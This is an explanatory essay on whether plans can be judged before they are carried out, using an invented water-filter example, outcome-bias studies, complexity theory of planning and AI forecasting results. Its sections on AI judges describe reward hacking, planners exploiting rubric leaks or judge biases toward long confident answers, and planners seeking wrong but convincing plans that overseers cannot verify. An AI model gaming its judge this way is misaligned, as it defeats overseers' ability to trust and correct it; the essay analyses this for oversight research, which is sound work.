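# Judging the quality of long-horizon plans and strategies before they are carried out

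## What judging a plan in advance involves

A long-horizon plan is a sequence of steps whose results arrive months or years after someone proposes it. Grant panels read such plans from research groups, investors from founders, and city councils from engineers. Somebody has to commit money and people before the results exist. The planner is the person or AI system that devises the plan, and the judge is the one that rates it before anyone carries it out. The horizon is the time between the proposal and the result that matters.

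AI systems now write plans of this kind too, which makes the old question of whether judging a plan is easier than devising it more important. Judging a plan in advance is like judging a meal from its recipe, because the result isn't there to examine. This weakens the common-sense case that judging is easier, which draws on examples such as people who can't cook but can tell a good meal from a bad one.

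In an invented example, a company that makes kitchen appliances wants to enter the market for home water filters, where the leading product sells for $60. It asks an AI system for a plan, and the system proposes an 18-month project to bring out a $40 filter. A small laboratory team would spend seven months developing a cheaper membrane, the sheet of material that holds back contaminants. Engineers would then spend six months building a pilot line, a small production line that shows whether a machine can make the membrane as well as the laboratory did. In the last five months, the company would sell the filter through two retail chains. The plan combines research, engineering and business, and the managing director asks a judge to assess it before deciding whether to pay for it.

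### Three questions for the judge

Someone judging a plan might ask whether it is internally sound, meaning that its steps fit together and the budget and staff cover them. In a plan for a new membrane product, for example, the engineers need a finished membrane sample before they order machinery, and the safety certificate has to arrive before retailers will stock the product. A judge with some knowledge of the trade can settle most of this from the document itself.

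She might instead want to know how likely the plan is to succeed, which calls for a forecast. Suppose the judge gives the membrane a 50% chance of working, the pilot line a 70% chance if the membrane works, and the retail launch a 60% chance if both do. Multiplying these gives the plan a 21% chance of success. The plan can still be sound, meaning that its steps fit together without mistakes, because success also depends on how the polymers and machines perform and whether shoppers buy the product.

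Writers on business strategy have long distinguished between these two. Richard Rumelt proposed testing a strategy for consistency, consonance (whether it fits conditions outside the firm), advantage and feasibility. According to a summary by the management-training site Mind Tools, a strategy that does not pass every test has serious flaws, while one that passes all four is better placed to succeed but may still fail.

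Or the managing director might have a rival plan and want to know which of the two is better. In the rival plan, the company licenses an existing membrane and sells the filter at $50. The rival plan's schedule books the same technician for two jobs in month five, which will delay the work by a couple of weeks. It is still twice as likely to succeed as the first plan, but it earns much less if it does.

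| | New membrane | Licensed membrane |
|---|---|---|
| Internally sound? | Yes | No, one clash in the schedule |
| Chance of success | 21% | 43% |
| Gain if it succeeds | $12 million | $3 million |
| Loss if it fails | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Average result | $1.3 million gain | $0.7 million gain |

The new membrane rates better on soundness and average result, but it has a lower chance of success. Which membrane to choose also depends on how much the company can afford to lose. If a loss of $1.5 million would close it down, the licensed membrane is probably the better choice, even though its average result is worse.

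Comparing plans can also be much easier than forecasting their outcomes. If two versions of the new-membrane plan differ only in the date of the safety certificate application, month eight in one and month twelve in the other, a judge can be nearly certain that the earlier date is better and still have no idea whether either version will work.

Judges give different answers to these questions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. They asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans for 100 research goals with those the same model wrote before training. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 72.5% of comparisons for soundness and in 73.4% when asked which plan would lead to better research outcomes. They preferred it in only 36.4% for feasibility, which meant having fewer unnecessary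 steps and less needless complexity. Asking only which plan was "better" would not have revealed this difference. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% reflects only what the experts expected.

### Plan quality and luck

A plan's quality is how good its results can be expected to be, given what the people choosing it could have known at the time. If the company goes ahead with the new membrane and it fails, the failure alone does not make the plan bad. The judge put the chance of failure at 79%, and the company accepted that risk for the $12 million. The decision theorist Ward Edwards made the same point in 1984, describing every real decision as a bet to be rated by its stakes and odds. But the failure was not bad luck if a published paper had already shown that this type of membrane clogs in hard water and nobody at the company looked, because the company could have known.

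People readily accept this distinction but fail to apply it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one account, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients die from it. The students had all the information the physician had, yet on average they rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

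Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias, meaning that people let the result affect their rating of a decision even when the result gives no information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had all shown the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both endings, which let some remember and repeat an earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. However, most of them thought the outcome should count, and only 44 said it should not. Those 44 showed the bias too, but for the rest, the difference in ratings may be less a mistake than a different idea of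 what makes a decision good.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the managing director's situation because it tested whom people would trust with the next decision. Students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card paying each $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, put the card back and then switched to the ordinary deck. Drawing a red card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck and drawing a black one is a reason to leave it, so switching was a better choice after a loss than after a win. Even so, 13 of the 29 students who read about a winning classmate became more willing to let that person decide for them, compared with 3 of the 29 who read about a losing one. A company that promotes planners because their last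 project worked out may be making the same mistake.

Results still carry information. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who does not know what a decision-maker knew can reasonably infer something from the result, and that people can learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. One failed filter is almost no evidence about whether a forecast of a 21% chance of success was accurate. But if a judge gave that forecast to a hundred unrelated plans and fifty succeeded, the forecasts were much too low.

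Two measures assess how well judges do this. Predictive validity is the correlation between judges' advance scores and the later results. Pairwise accuracy is how often a judge picks the better of two plans, where 50% is chance. Both measures require many plans, so that luck averages out, and judges must record their scores before anyone knows the results. Scores given afterwards are subject to outcome bias and to hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overstate how probable a known result had looked beforehand.

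### What "easier" could mean

Suppose the company wants the AI system to write the plan and its own staff to judge it. That arrangement looks attractive if judging is easier than planning, but "easier" could mean that judging takes less time, requires less expertise, or produces fewer errors for the same effort. A quick judgment can still require a lot of expertise. A retail buyer who retired after thirty years might see within a minute that no chain will take on a new product in month fourteen, because chains fill their shelves earlier in the year.

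A fair comparison of the hours spent planning and judging has to hold the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the verdict to some standard, since anybody can reach a verdict in a second by tossing a coin. Goel and colleagues allotted 45 minutes to each expert comparison, and three experts looked at each of the 100 goals, so the whole study took 225 hours. The plans were limited to 750 words, which a language model can write in a minute or two, so judging took far longer than planning. A human researcher might have needed days to write the same plan, and then planning would have taken longer, so a claim about time has to specify who the planner is. Because nobody ran the experiments in the plans, nobody knows whether 45 minutes was enough to judge them accurately. Computer scientists have a formal argument that checking a solution can take less computation than finding one, but whether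 it applies to plans like these is a separate question.

If judges who could not have devised a plan scored it in advance, and their scores matched later results about as well as specialists' scores did, that would be good evidence that judging takes less expertise than planning. The evidence is weaker if the judges had outside help, as the grader that Goel and colleagues used in training did. That grader was a copy of the untrained model, so it had no more expertise than the planner did at the start. But it graded each plan item by item against a rubric, a list of requirements that another model had drawn up from a published paper by researchers who had already worked on the problem. Goel and colleagues say that giving the grader this private information is what makes checking easier than writing. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it is weak evidence that judging takes less expertise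 in general, because the rubric supplied the expertise. For the $40 filter, there is no published paper from which to draw up a rubric.

A detail from a later project points the other way. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, trained three sizes of model to write research plans. The two larger ones graded their own plans during training. The smallest could write plans but could not grade them well enough, even with a rubric in hand, and a larger model had to do it. (Its plans were poor too, so this does not show that grading is the harder task.)

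To compare errors, the cleanest test would hold effort equal. One team would spend forty hours devising a filter plan, while another spent forty hours choosing among plans that others had written. The experimenters would then carry out both teams' plans and repeat the test with many products. If the choosers got better results, judging would be easier in the sense that a manager probably cares about most. Such a test would be prohibitively expensive with 18-month plans. Measuring only judges' errors would cost less, but it can show that judging is hard without showing whether devising is harder. The result also depends on which plans are in the test, because any judge will do well if half of them are absurd.

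### Why the answer matters for AI

Developers can use judgements of plans as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and strengthens the behaviour that earns higher reward, the judge's score can serve as the reward. Scoring a plan is faster than carrying it out. Goel and colleagues note that running the experiments in a research plan is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues add that a research plan has no answer for a computer to check, and that expert reviewers cannot assess as many plans as training requires.

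Judgements can also serve as a check before action. The AI system proposes a plan, and the company signs for the machinery only if the judge approves it.

Both uses fail if the judge cannot tell good plans from merely plausible ones. The company then loses its $1.5 million on a plan that read well. In training, the harm extends beyond one plan, because the planner learns to produce more of whatever the judge mistook for quality. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

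Wang and colleagues examined earlier collections of research goals and rubrics and found that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the requirements could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could raise its score just by paraphrasing the question. In the filter company example, a plan would earn marks for promising a membrane that is cheap, safe and ready in seven months, which is only what the company asked for. Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% by drawing the question and the requirements from different parts of each paper.

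AI judges also have weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites studies in which language models acting as judges favoured longer answers, an authoritative tone and fluent style, none of which makes an answer correct. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a case in which an AI judge compared systems that made sequences of decisions about when to intervene, and ranked the one with the worst outcome score first. That system recommended too many interventions, in long, confident answers. Because the outcome scores came from a simulation, the case illustrates how a judge can go wrong but is weak evidence of how often judges do.

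Developers can supervise an AI planner in two broad ways. Process-based supervision rewards it for steps that a supervisor approves in advance, without using their later results. For the filter plan, the reward would depend entirely on the supervisor's opinion of the membrane work, the pilot line and the retail launch. Outcome-based supervision rewards the planner according to the measured results of its actions, which for the filter means waiting 18 months. The research organisation Ought, which favours process-based supervision, argues that such results are very costly or impossible to collect for many long-horizon tasks.

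## Whether checking a plan takes less computation than finding one

A supervisor who rewards a plan's steps before they are carried out must judge steps that she often could not have devised herself. The usual argument that she can do this is that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check, and that plans are solutions of this kind, so a judge can supervise a planner more capable than she is.

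In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike proposes to build on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in that much code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can check whether it is one with much less effort than finding it would have taken.

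### P and NP

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check. A checker only has to confirm that each of the completed grid's 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. A puzzle with 50 empty cells can be filled in 9^50 ways, a 48-digit number. Good solving methods skip nearly all of these but still have to search.

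Computer scientists compare checking a solution with finding one by how the work grows as the puzzle grows. Checking a 25×25 Sudoku means looking at 75 rows, columns and boxes, instead of the 27 in a 9×9 grid. Nobody knows a method of solving Sudoku in which the work is certain to grow this slowly.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if given the right evidence. For example, a completed grid is evidence that a grid puzzle has a solution.

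Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) also has solutions that it can verify in polynomial time (the class NP). Whether the reverse is true is an open question (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). Most computer scientists think it is not, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems are much harder to solve than to check, though it is not yet clear whether planning is one of them.

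### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people read too much into the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He says the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, which by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It therefore supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems of that kind.

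His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop on their own. It is easy to write one, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program halts. A judge could run the program and wait. If it stops, she has her answer, but if it is still running after a year, she can't tell whether it would have stopped the next day.

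One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments, but a judge who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, she can send back any program she can't understand and ask for another. Someone else suggested requiring the planner to submit a proof with the program, so that the judge can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

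A second example from the comments shows that supporting evidence can make checking much faster. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to confirm that a huge number is the product of exactly two primes. If the planner also provides the two primes, the computer can check this quickly.

A judge at the filter company who rejected everything she could not verify would avoid some bad plans, but she would also lose the ambitious ones. She would have to reject the new membrane, for example, because nobody can prove in advance that it will work. She also has to notice when she can't verify a plan. She would miss a plan that is wrong but convincing, and according to another reply, a planner may be searching for exactly such plans.

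Vanessa Kosoy defended the mathematics differently, pointing out in a comment that P and NP classify questions, such as whether a puzzle has any solution. For such a question, checking never has to take more computation than solving, because the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem from scratch. This is correct, but it doesn't help a judge who is weaker than the planner and can't redo the planner's work.

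### Confirming a flaw and ruling flaws out

Leike's example depends on someone pointing out the bug, which makes a large difference. One participant in the same discussion had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Another participant objected that a judge who confirms one problem after another still doesn't know whether any remain.

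A critic can show that a plan has a flaw by pointing to it, so the question of whether a plan has a flaw resembles a problem in NP. Showing that a plan has no flaws requires ruling out everything that could go wrong. Co-NP is the class of problems where a "no" is quick to confirm with the right evidence but a "yes" may not be. According to another comment on Wentworth's post, the question of whether a plan is free of hidden harmful content is closer to co-NP than to NP.

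Suppose a critic tells the managing director that month fourteen is too late for the retail chains. She can confirm that with a phone call, but no number of calls can rule out other flaws in the plan. Critics therefore help her reject bad plans much more than they help her approve good ones. Even arguments about a specific flaw are easier to settle for software than for plans, because programmers can attack a program to test for a security hole, while settling an argument about the filter launch that way would require launching the filter.

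### Problems without a written test

Many everyday problems are not in NP. A comment under Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives the example of choosing a refrigerator. The shopper wants the one that is best by their own long-term values but can't write a formal test that only the best refrigerator would pass. An exact simulation of the shopper wouldn't solve this, because what people say they value and what they choose can both differ from what they value in the long run.

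Someone replied that this has little to do with computation. Counting all the solutions to a large logical formula is extremely slow, but the procedure is easy to describe: try every possibility and keep a tally. Nobody can describe a procedure, even a slow one, for choosing a good refrigerator. Choosing one is therefore not a problem in the sense that complexity theory uses, so we can't use the theory to determine whether it is easier than designing one.

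The filter plan is slightly different. The company could write down a test, such as selling 100,000 filters at a profit by month eighteen, and an accountant could apply it in an afternoon, but only at the end of the horizon. Before then, the judge has to forecast whether the plan will pass.

In a later post, Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who by Wentworth's account thinks that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth believes that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them, so their makers had no reason to do better. In the comments, he adds that a single property can prevent safe delegation if it is essential and hard to verify.

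A critic answered that unnoticed defects matter only if making a better product from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Both points can be true because they concern different decisions. The managing director needs to know whether judging is easier than planning when she decides whether to write the plan herself. Before spending $1.5 million because a judge approved the plan, she needs to know whether judging is easy enough for the judge to get it right.

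### Plans with known effects

Formal planning, a branch of computer science, avoids the refrigerator problem because its goals are exact, so it is a good place to test whether plans are hard to find and quick to check. One of its oldest languages is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. It describes the world with a list of facts, each either true or false, such as "the laboratory has a membrane sample" and "the machinery is on order". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which change some of the facts. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) defines a STRIPS plan as a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the final one.

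To check such a plan, a judge checks whether the first action's preconditions are true, updates the facts, and repeats this for each later action. At the end, she checks whether the goal is true. For a plan with 12 actions and 20 facts, that takes a few hundred look-ups at most.

Finding a plan can be far harder than checking one. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including all those in NP.

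Simplifying the actions doesn't make planning much easier. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) proves that planning remains PSPACE-complete when each action changes a single fact and has at most two preconditions. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves that planning is also PSPACE-complete in a family of more expressive languages.

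Checking a plan can be slow too if the plan is very long. Twenty true-or-false facts allow 1,048,576 different states, and in contrived cases even the shortest plan passes through a large share of them. But if the plan's length must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem, the question of whether a plan exists is in NP, and a judge can check any proposed plan quickly. Business and engineering plans are short enough to meet this condition. So the second premise holds when everyone knows exactly what each action will do.

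### Plans that depend on chance

Most actions in the filter plan could fail, so a judge can't just step through it. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies plans like this and uses building a sand castle as an example. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat to keep the waves off, and a quarter of the time if there isn't.

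In the plan "dig, dig, build", two attempts at digging give a 75% chance of a moat. The chance of a castle is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 44%.

Calculating a plan's chance of success is easy with two facts (moat and castle) and four possible states. With thirty facts, there are more than a billion states, and the chance of success is a sum over every route through them that ends at the goal. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether this chance exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete. A typical problem in PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the possible assignments of true and false to its variables. PP contains NP, so in the worst case, judging a plan that depends on chance is at least as hard as *solving* an enormous Sudoku.

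The result applies to plans whose actions come in a fixed order and which are no longer than the description of the problem. That description must be compact, listing facts instead of every possible state. Under the same conditions, Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is NP^PP-complete. This class covers problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP computation. Finding a plan therefore looks harder than judging one, although nobody has proved that any two of the classes P, NP, PP, NP^PP and PSPACE are different.

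For some other kinds of plan, the difference disappears or seems to reverse:

| Kind of plan | Description of the problem | Judging a given plan | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Lists every state | Quick (within P) | NP-complete |
| Fixed order | Lists facts | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Can repeat steps | Lists facts | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
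| Leaves the order open | Lists every state | PP-complete | NP-complete |

A plan that can repeat steps might have the laboratory reformulate the membrane until it passes a test. Checking such a plan is in the same complexity class as finding one.

The last row is the most surprising, because judging a plan appears to be harder than finding one. These plans leave the order of some steps to whoever carries them out, and a plan's score is its average chance of success over all the permitted orders. Ten steps that can be done in any order have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the judge has to average over all of them. The planner can avoid this by looking for a plan with a fixed order and submitting that, because if the average over all orders is above the threshold, at least one order must be above it too.

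Judging a plan is usually easier than these results suggest. Littman and colleagues note that simulating one random step takes little computation, so a judge with an accurate model can simulate the whole plan many times and count the successes. A thousand runs will usually put the estimate within about three percentage points of the true figure. That is accurate enough to distinguish the new membrane's 21% from the licensed membrane's 43%, but not to tell whether a plan's chance of success is just above or just below 50%, which is the sort of question that makes the exact problem so hard. A thousand runs would also almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million disaster.

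### Whether planning contains judging

Planners also face the difficulty of forecasting, since they have to predict where each candidate plan will lead as well as think of the candidates. On this view, planning includes judging, so anything that makes judging harder also makes planning harder.

The sand castle example supports the idea that checking a plan takes less computation than finding one. There are eight possible three-step plans. A planner who wants the best one has to assess all eight or find a shortcut, while a judge of "dig, dig, build" has to assess only that plan. The best plan is to skip the moat and try to build three times, which works about 58% of the time. The proofs by Littman and colleagues follow the same pattern. They set an upper bound on the difficulty of finding a plan by supposing that a computer guesses one and then evaluates it.

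But planners can keep to designs they understand instead of considering every possible plan, while the judge has to assess whatever plan it is given. *Design, Implement and Verify* makes a similar point about software. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. Programmers can still write reliable software because they develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to prove that it works.

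An engineer who has built six pilot lines can design a seventh that she knows will run. A judge who has never built one sees only the drawings and may need weeks to learn what the engineer already knew. Planning is easier than checking in this case because the planner did much of the forecasting on earlier projects. The plans that leave the order of steps open are an exact version of this case, since the planner can choose a type of plan that is easy to assess and the judge can't.

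Judges can respond by limiting what they accept. Many websites accept a simpler format instead of raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. The filter company could likewise accept only plans that use proven suppliers and processes, or require the planner to attach test data for each claim. Either rule would make the judge's work much easier, but a rule strict enough to guarantee that every plan is easy to judge would also exclude the new membrane.

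The argument that planning includes judging is sound when the planner and judge know the same things and consider the same plans. It fails when the planner knows things the judge doesn't, as would often be the case when an AI system is more capable than its supervisor.

### Hard cases and typical plans

All of these results concern the worst case. Unless P equals PSPACE, no method solves every instance of a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, but most instances that people encounter might still be easy. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planning programs work well in practice despite Bylander's theorem. Bylander himself attributed this to the programs' use of particular features of each domain.

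Difficulty also varies widely between domains. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) reports Malte Helmert's analysis of the problems in a competition for planning programs. Directing aircraft on the ground at an airport is PSPACE-complete. For a problem about setting up applications on mobile phones, deciding whether any plan exists is in P, but deciding whether one can finish within a given time is NP-complete. A company usually faces a question like the one about time, because it could easily write *some* plan for selling filters but wants one that is quick and cheap.

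Worst-case results also describe how work grows as problems get larger, but the filter plan has perhaps a dozen steps. A laptop could evaluate a model of it in less than a second, whatever the general problem's complexity class.

However, somebody has to supply the model. In formal planning, the judge receives a correct list of actions, effects and probabilities, but the judge of the filter plan had to estimate the 50%, 70% and 60% herself. If the membrane's real chance of working is 20%, the plan's chance of success is about 8%, not 21%, and more computation with her figures would not reveal the mistake.

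## Forecasting what a plan will lead to

The judge forecast those three figures by listing what had to go right, estimating the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones had held, and multiplying the estimates. A careful judge would also allow for anything missing from her list. People and AI systems forecast many things reasonably well, but most of the evidence comes from questions unlike "what will happen if we carry out this plan?"

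### From conditions to a probability

When a judge estimates the chance of passing each stage of a plan, she should assume that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose an engineering plan has ten stages, and teams pass each one 90% of the time on average. Multiplying the ten averages gives a 35% chance of finishing. But if half of all teams are strong and pass each stage 99% of the time, while the rest are weak and pass 81% of the time, the average at each stage is still 90%, yet 51% of teams finish all ten. A team that has passed six stages is probably a strong one, so the judge should give it a better than 90% chance of passing the seventh. If she ignores this, she will be too pessimistic, and dividing the plan into more stages will make the error worse.

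She will also be too pessimistic if she considers only one route to success. If the retail chains turn down the filter, the company might sell it online. If online sales rescued a quarter of failed launches, the chance of success at the last stage would rise from 60% to 70%, and the whole plan's chance from 21% to about 25%.

Other omissions make her too optimistic. The chief chemist might resign, or a competitor might halve its price. Each is unlikely in any one month, so it is easy to leave out. If a mishap has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one mishap in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. They note that people reliably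 underestimate how fast such risks add up. For the filter plan, a 1% monthly chance of a fatal surprise comes to about 17% over 18 months, which lowers the plan's chance of success from 21% to 17.5%. The judge can't list every surprise, but she can look up how often similar projects failed, since those records include failures caused by surprises.

Small errors also multiply. The real chance of success is 12% (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5) if the judge was 10 percentage points too optimistic at every stage, and 34% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7) if she was 10 points too pessimistic. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a judge who likes the team will probably be too optimistic at every stage.

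This range is wide enough to change the decision. At a 34% chance of success, the new membrane earns an average of $3.0 million. At 12%, it earns about $0.1 million, less than the licensed membrane's $0.7 million. The licensed membrane earns more on average if the new membrane's chance of success is below about 16%.

### When comparing plans is easier

Suppose the laboratory could make the new membrane from either a coated polymer, with a 50% chance of working, or a woven one, with a 40% chance. Both versions would use the same pilot line and retail launch. The judge knows little about those later stages and puts their combined chance of success anywhere between 20% and 60%. The coated version then has a 10% to 30% chance of succeeding overall, and the woven version has an 8% to 24% chance. These ranges mostly overlap, but the coated version is more likely to succeed whatever the true chance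 for the later stages is, because both versions' chances are multiplied by that same number.

She can even decide whether the coated polymer is worth paying more for. Success is worth $13.5 million more than failure, so if the coated polymer costs an extra $200,000 to develop, it is worth the money as long as the later stages have a combined chance of success above 15%, which she can be confident of without a good forecast of those stages.

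The uncertainty doesn't cancel if the plans depend on different things. The new membrane might clog in hard water, while the owner of the licensed membrane might raise the license fee. A $50 filter may also sell differently from a $40 one. If the errors in the judge's two forecasts have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the error in their difference has variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

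Suppose a judge forecasts the results of two plans, and the error in each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the plans share most of their unknowns, the error in the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is 14 points, so the comparison is less certain than either forecast alone. If one plan is truly 10 points better and the errors follow a bell curve, the judge picks the better plan about 99% of the time when the plans are similar and about 76% of the time when they are unrelated.

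Plans that appear to share a stage may actually differ at that stage. For example, if the coated polymer tears easily, the pilot line is less likely to work with it, so the judge has to forecast that stage separately for each version.

### Accuracy over long horizons

Forecasts of events years away should be less accurate than forecasts of events next month, but few people have measured by how much. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so if half of someone's predictions came true, readers can't tell whether that person was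 well calibrated at 50% confidence or overconfident at 90%. Judging whether the questions were hard also requires a simple method to compare against, such as extending a trend.

The evidence is better for horizons of around a year. A footnote to Muehlhauser's article describes results from the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that identified "superforecasters", the people with the best records. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely side of a yes-or-no question. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. The filter plan's horizon is longer, at 18 months, but these results suggest that a judge's skill could matter a lot there too.

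The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead that project, wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier research had declined toward chance for forecasts five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected from this description.

Tetlock later obtained results for 25-year forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers once the longest horizon had passed. Their further analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), uses the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than one that didn't,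 with ties counting half. It is a form of pairwise accuracy, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

These figures are impressive for a quarter of a century, and a decision-maker could have used them. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that someone who acted whenever specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear within five years at 30% or more would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms for only 4% of the countries that didn't go nuclear.

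But Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and some of the questions were easy. Many people could have seen in 1988 that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to test a bomb. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear. Specialists also gave Iran an average 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, higher than the generalists did. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody knows how close Iran came to making that forecast look right.

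The difference between the two subjects is probably more useful for judging a plan than the scores. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that they are obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. By the same reasoning, a polymer chemist's forecast of whether the membrane will work may deserve more weight than a marketing expert's forecast of whether shoppers will buy it a year later.

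### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have quickly narrowed the gap with superforecasters on shorter-term questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

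Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, where a computer's speed at looking things up is a large advantage. Others come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those too. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on the platform questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

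Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity, though it has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

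In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a direct contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, a margin that luck could explain. They had won a similar contest by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

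The contest also covered only four months. AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over several years. One forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better over those longer periods. For an 18-month plan, a company can only assume that skill at four months carries over.

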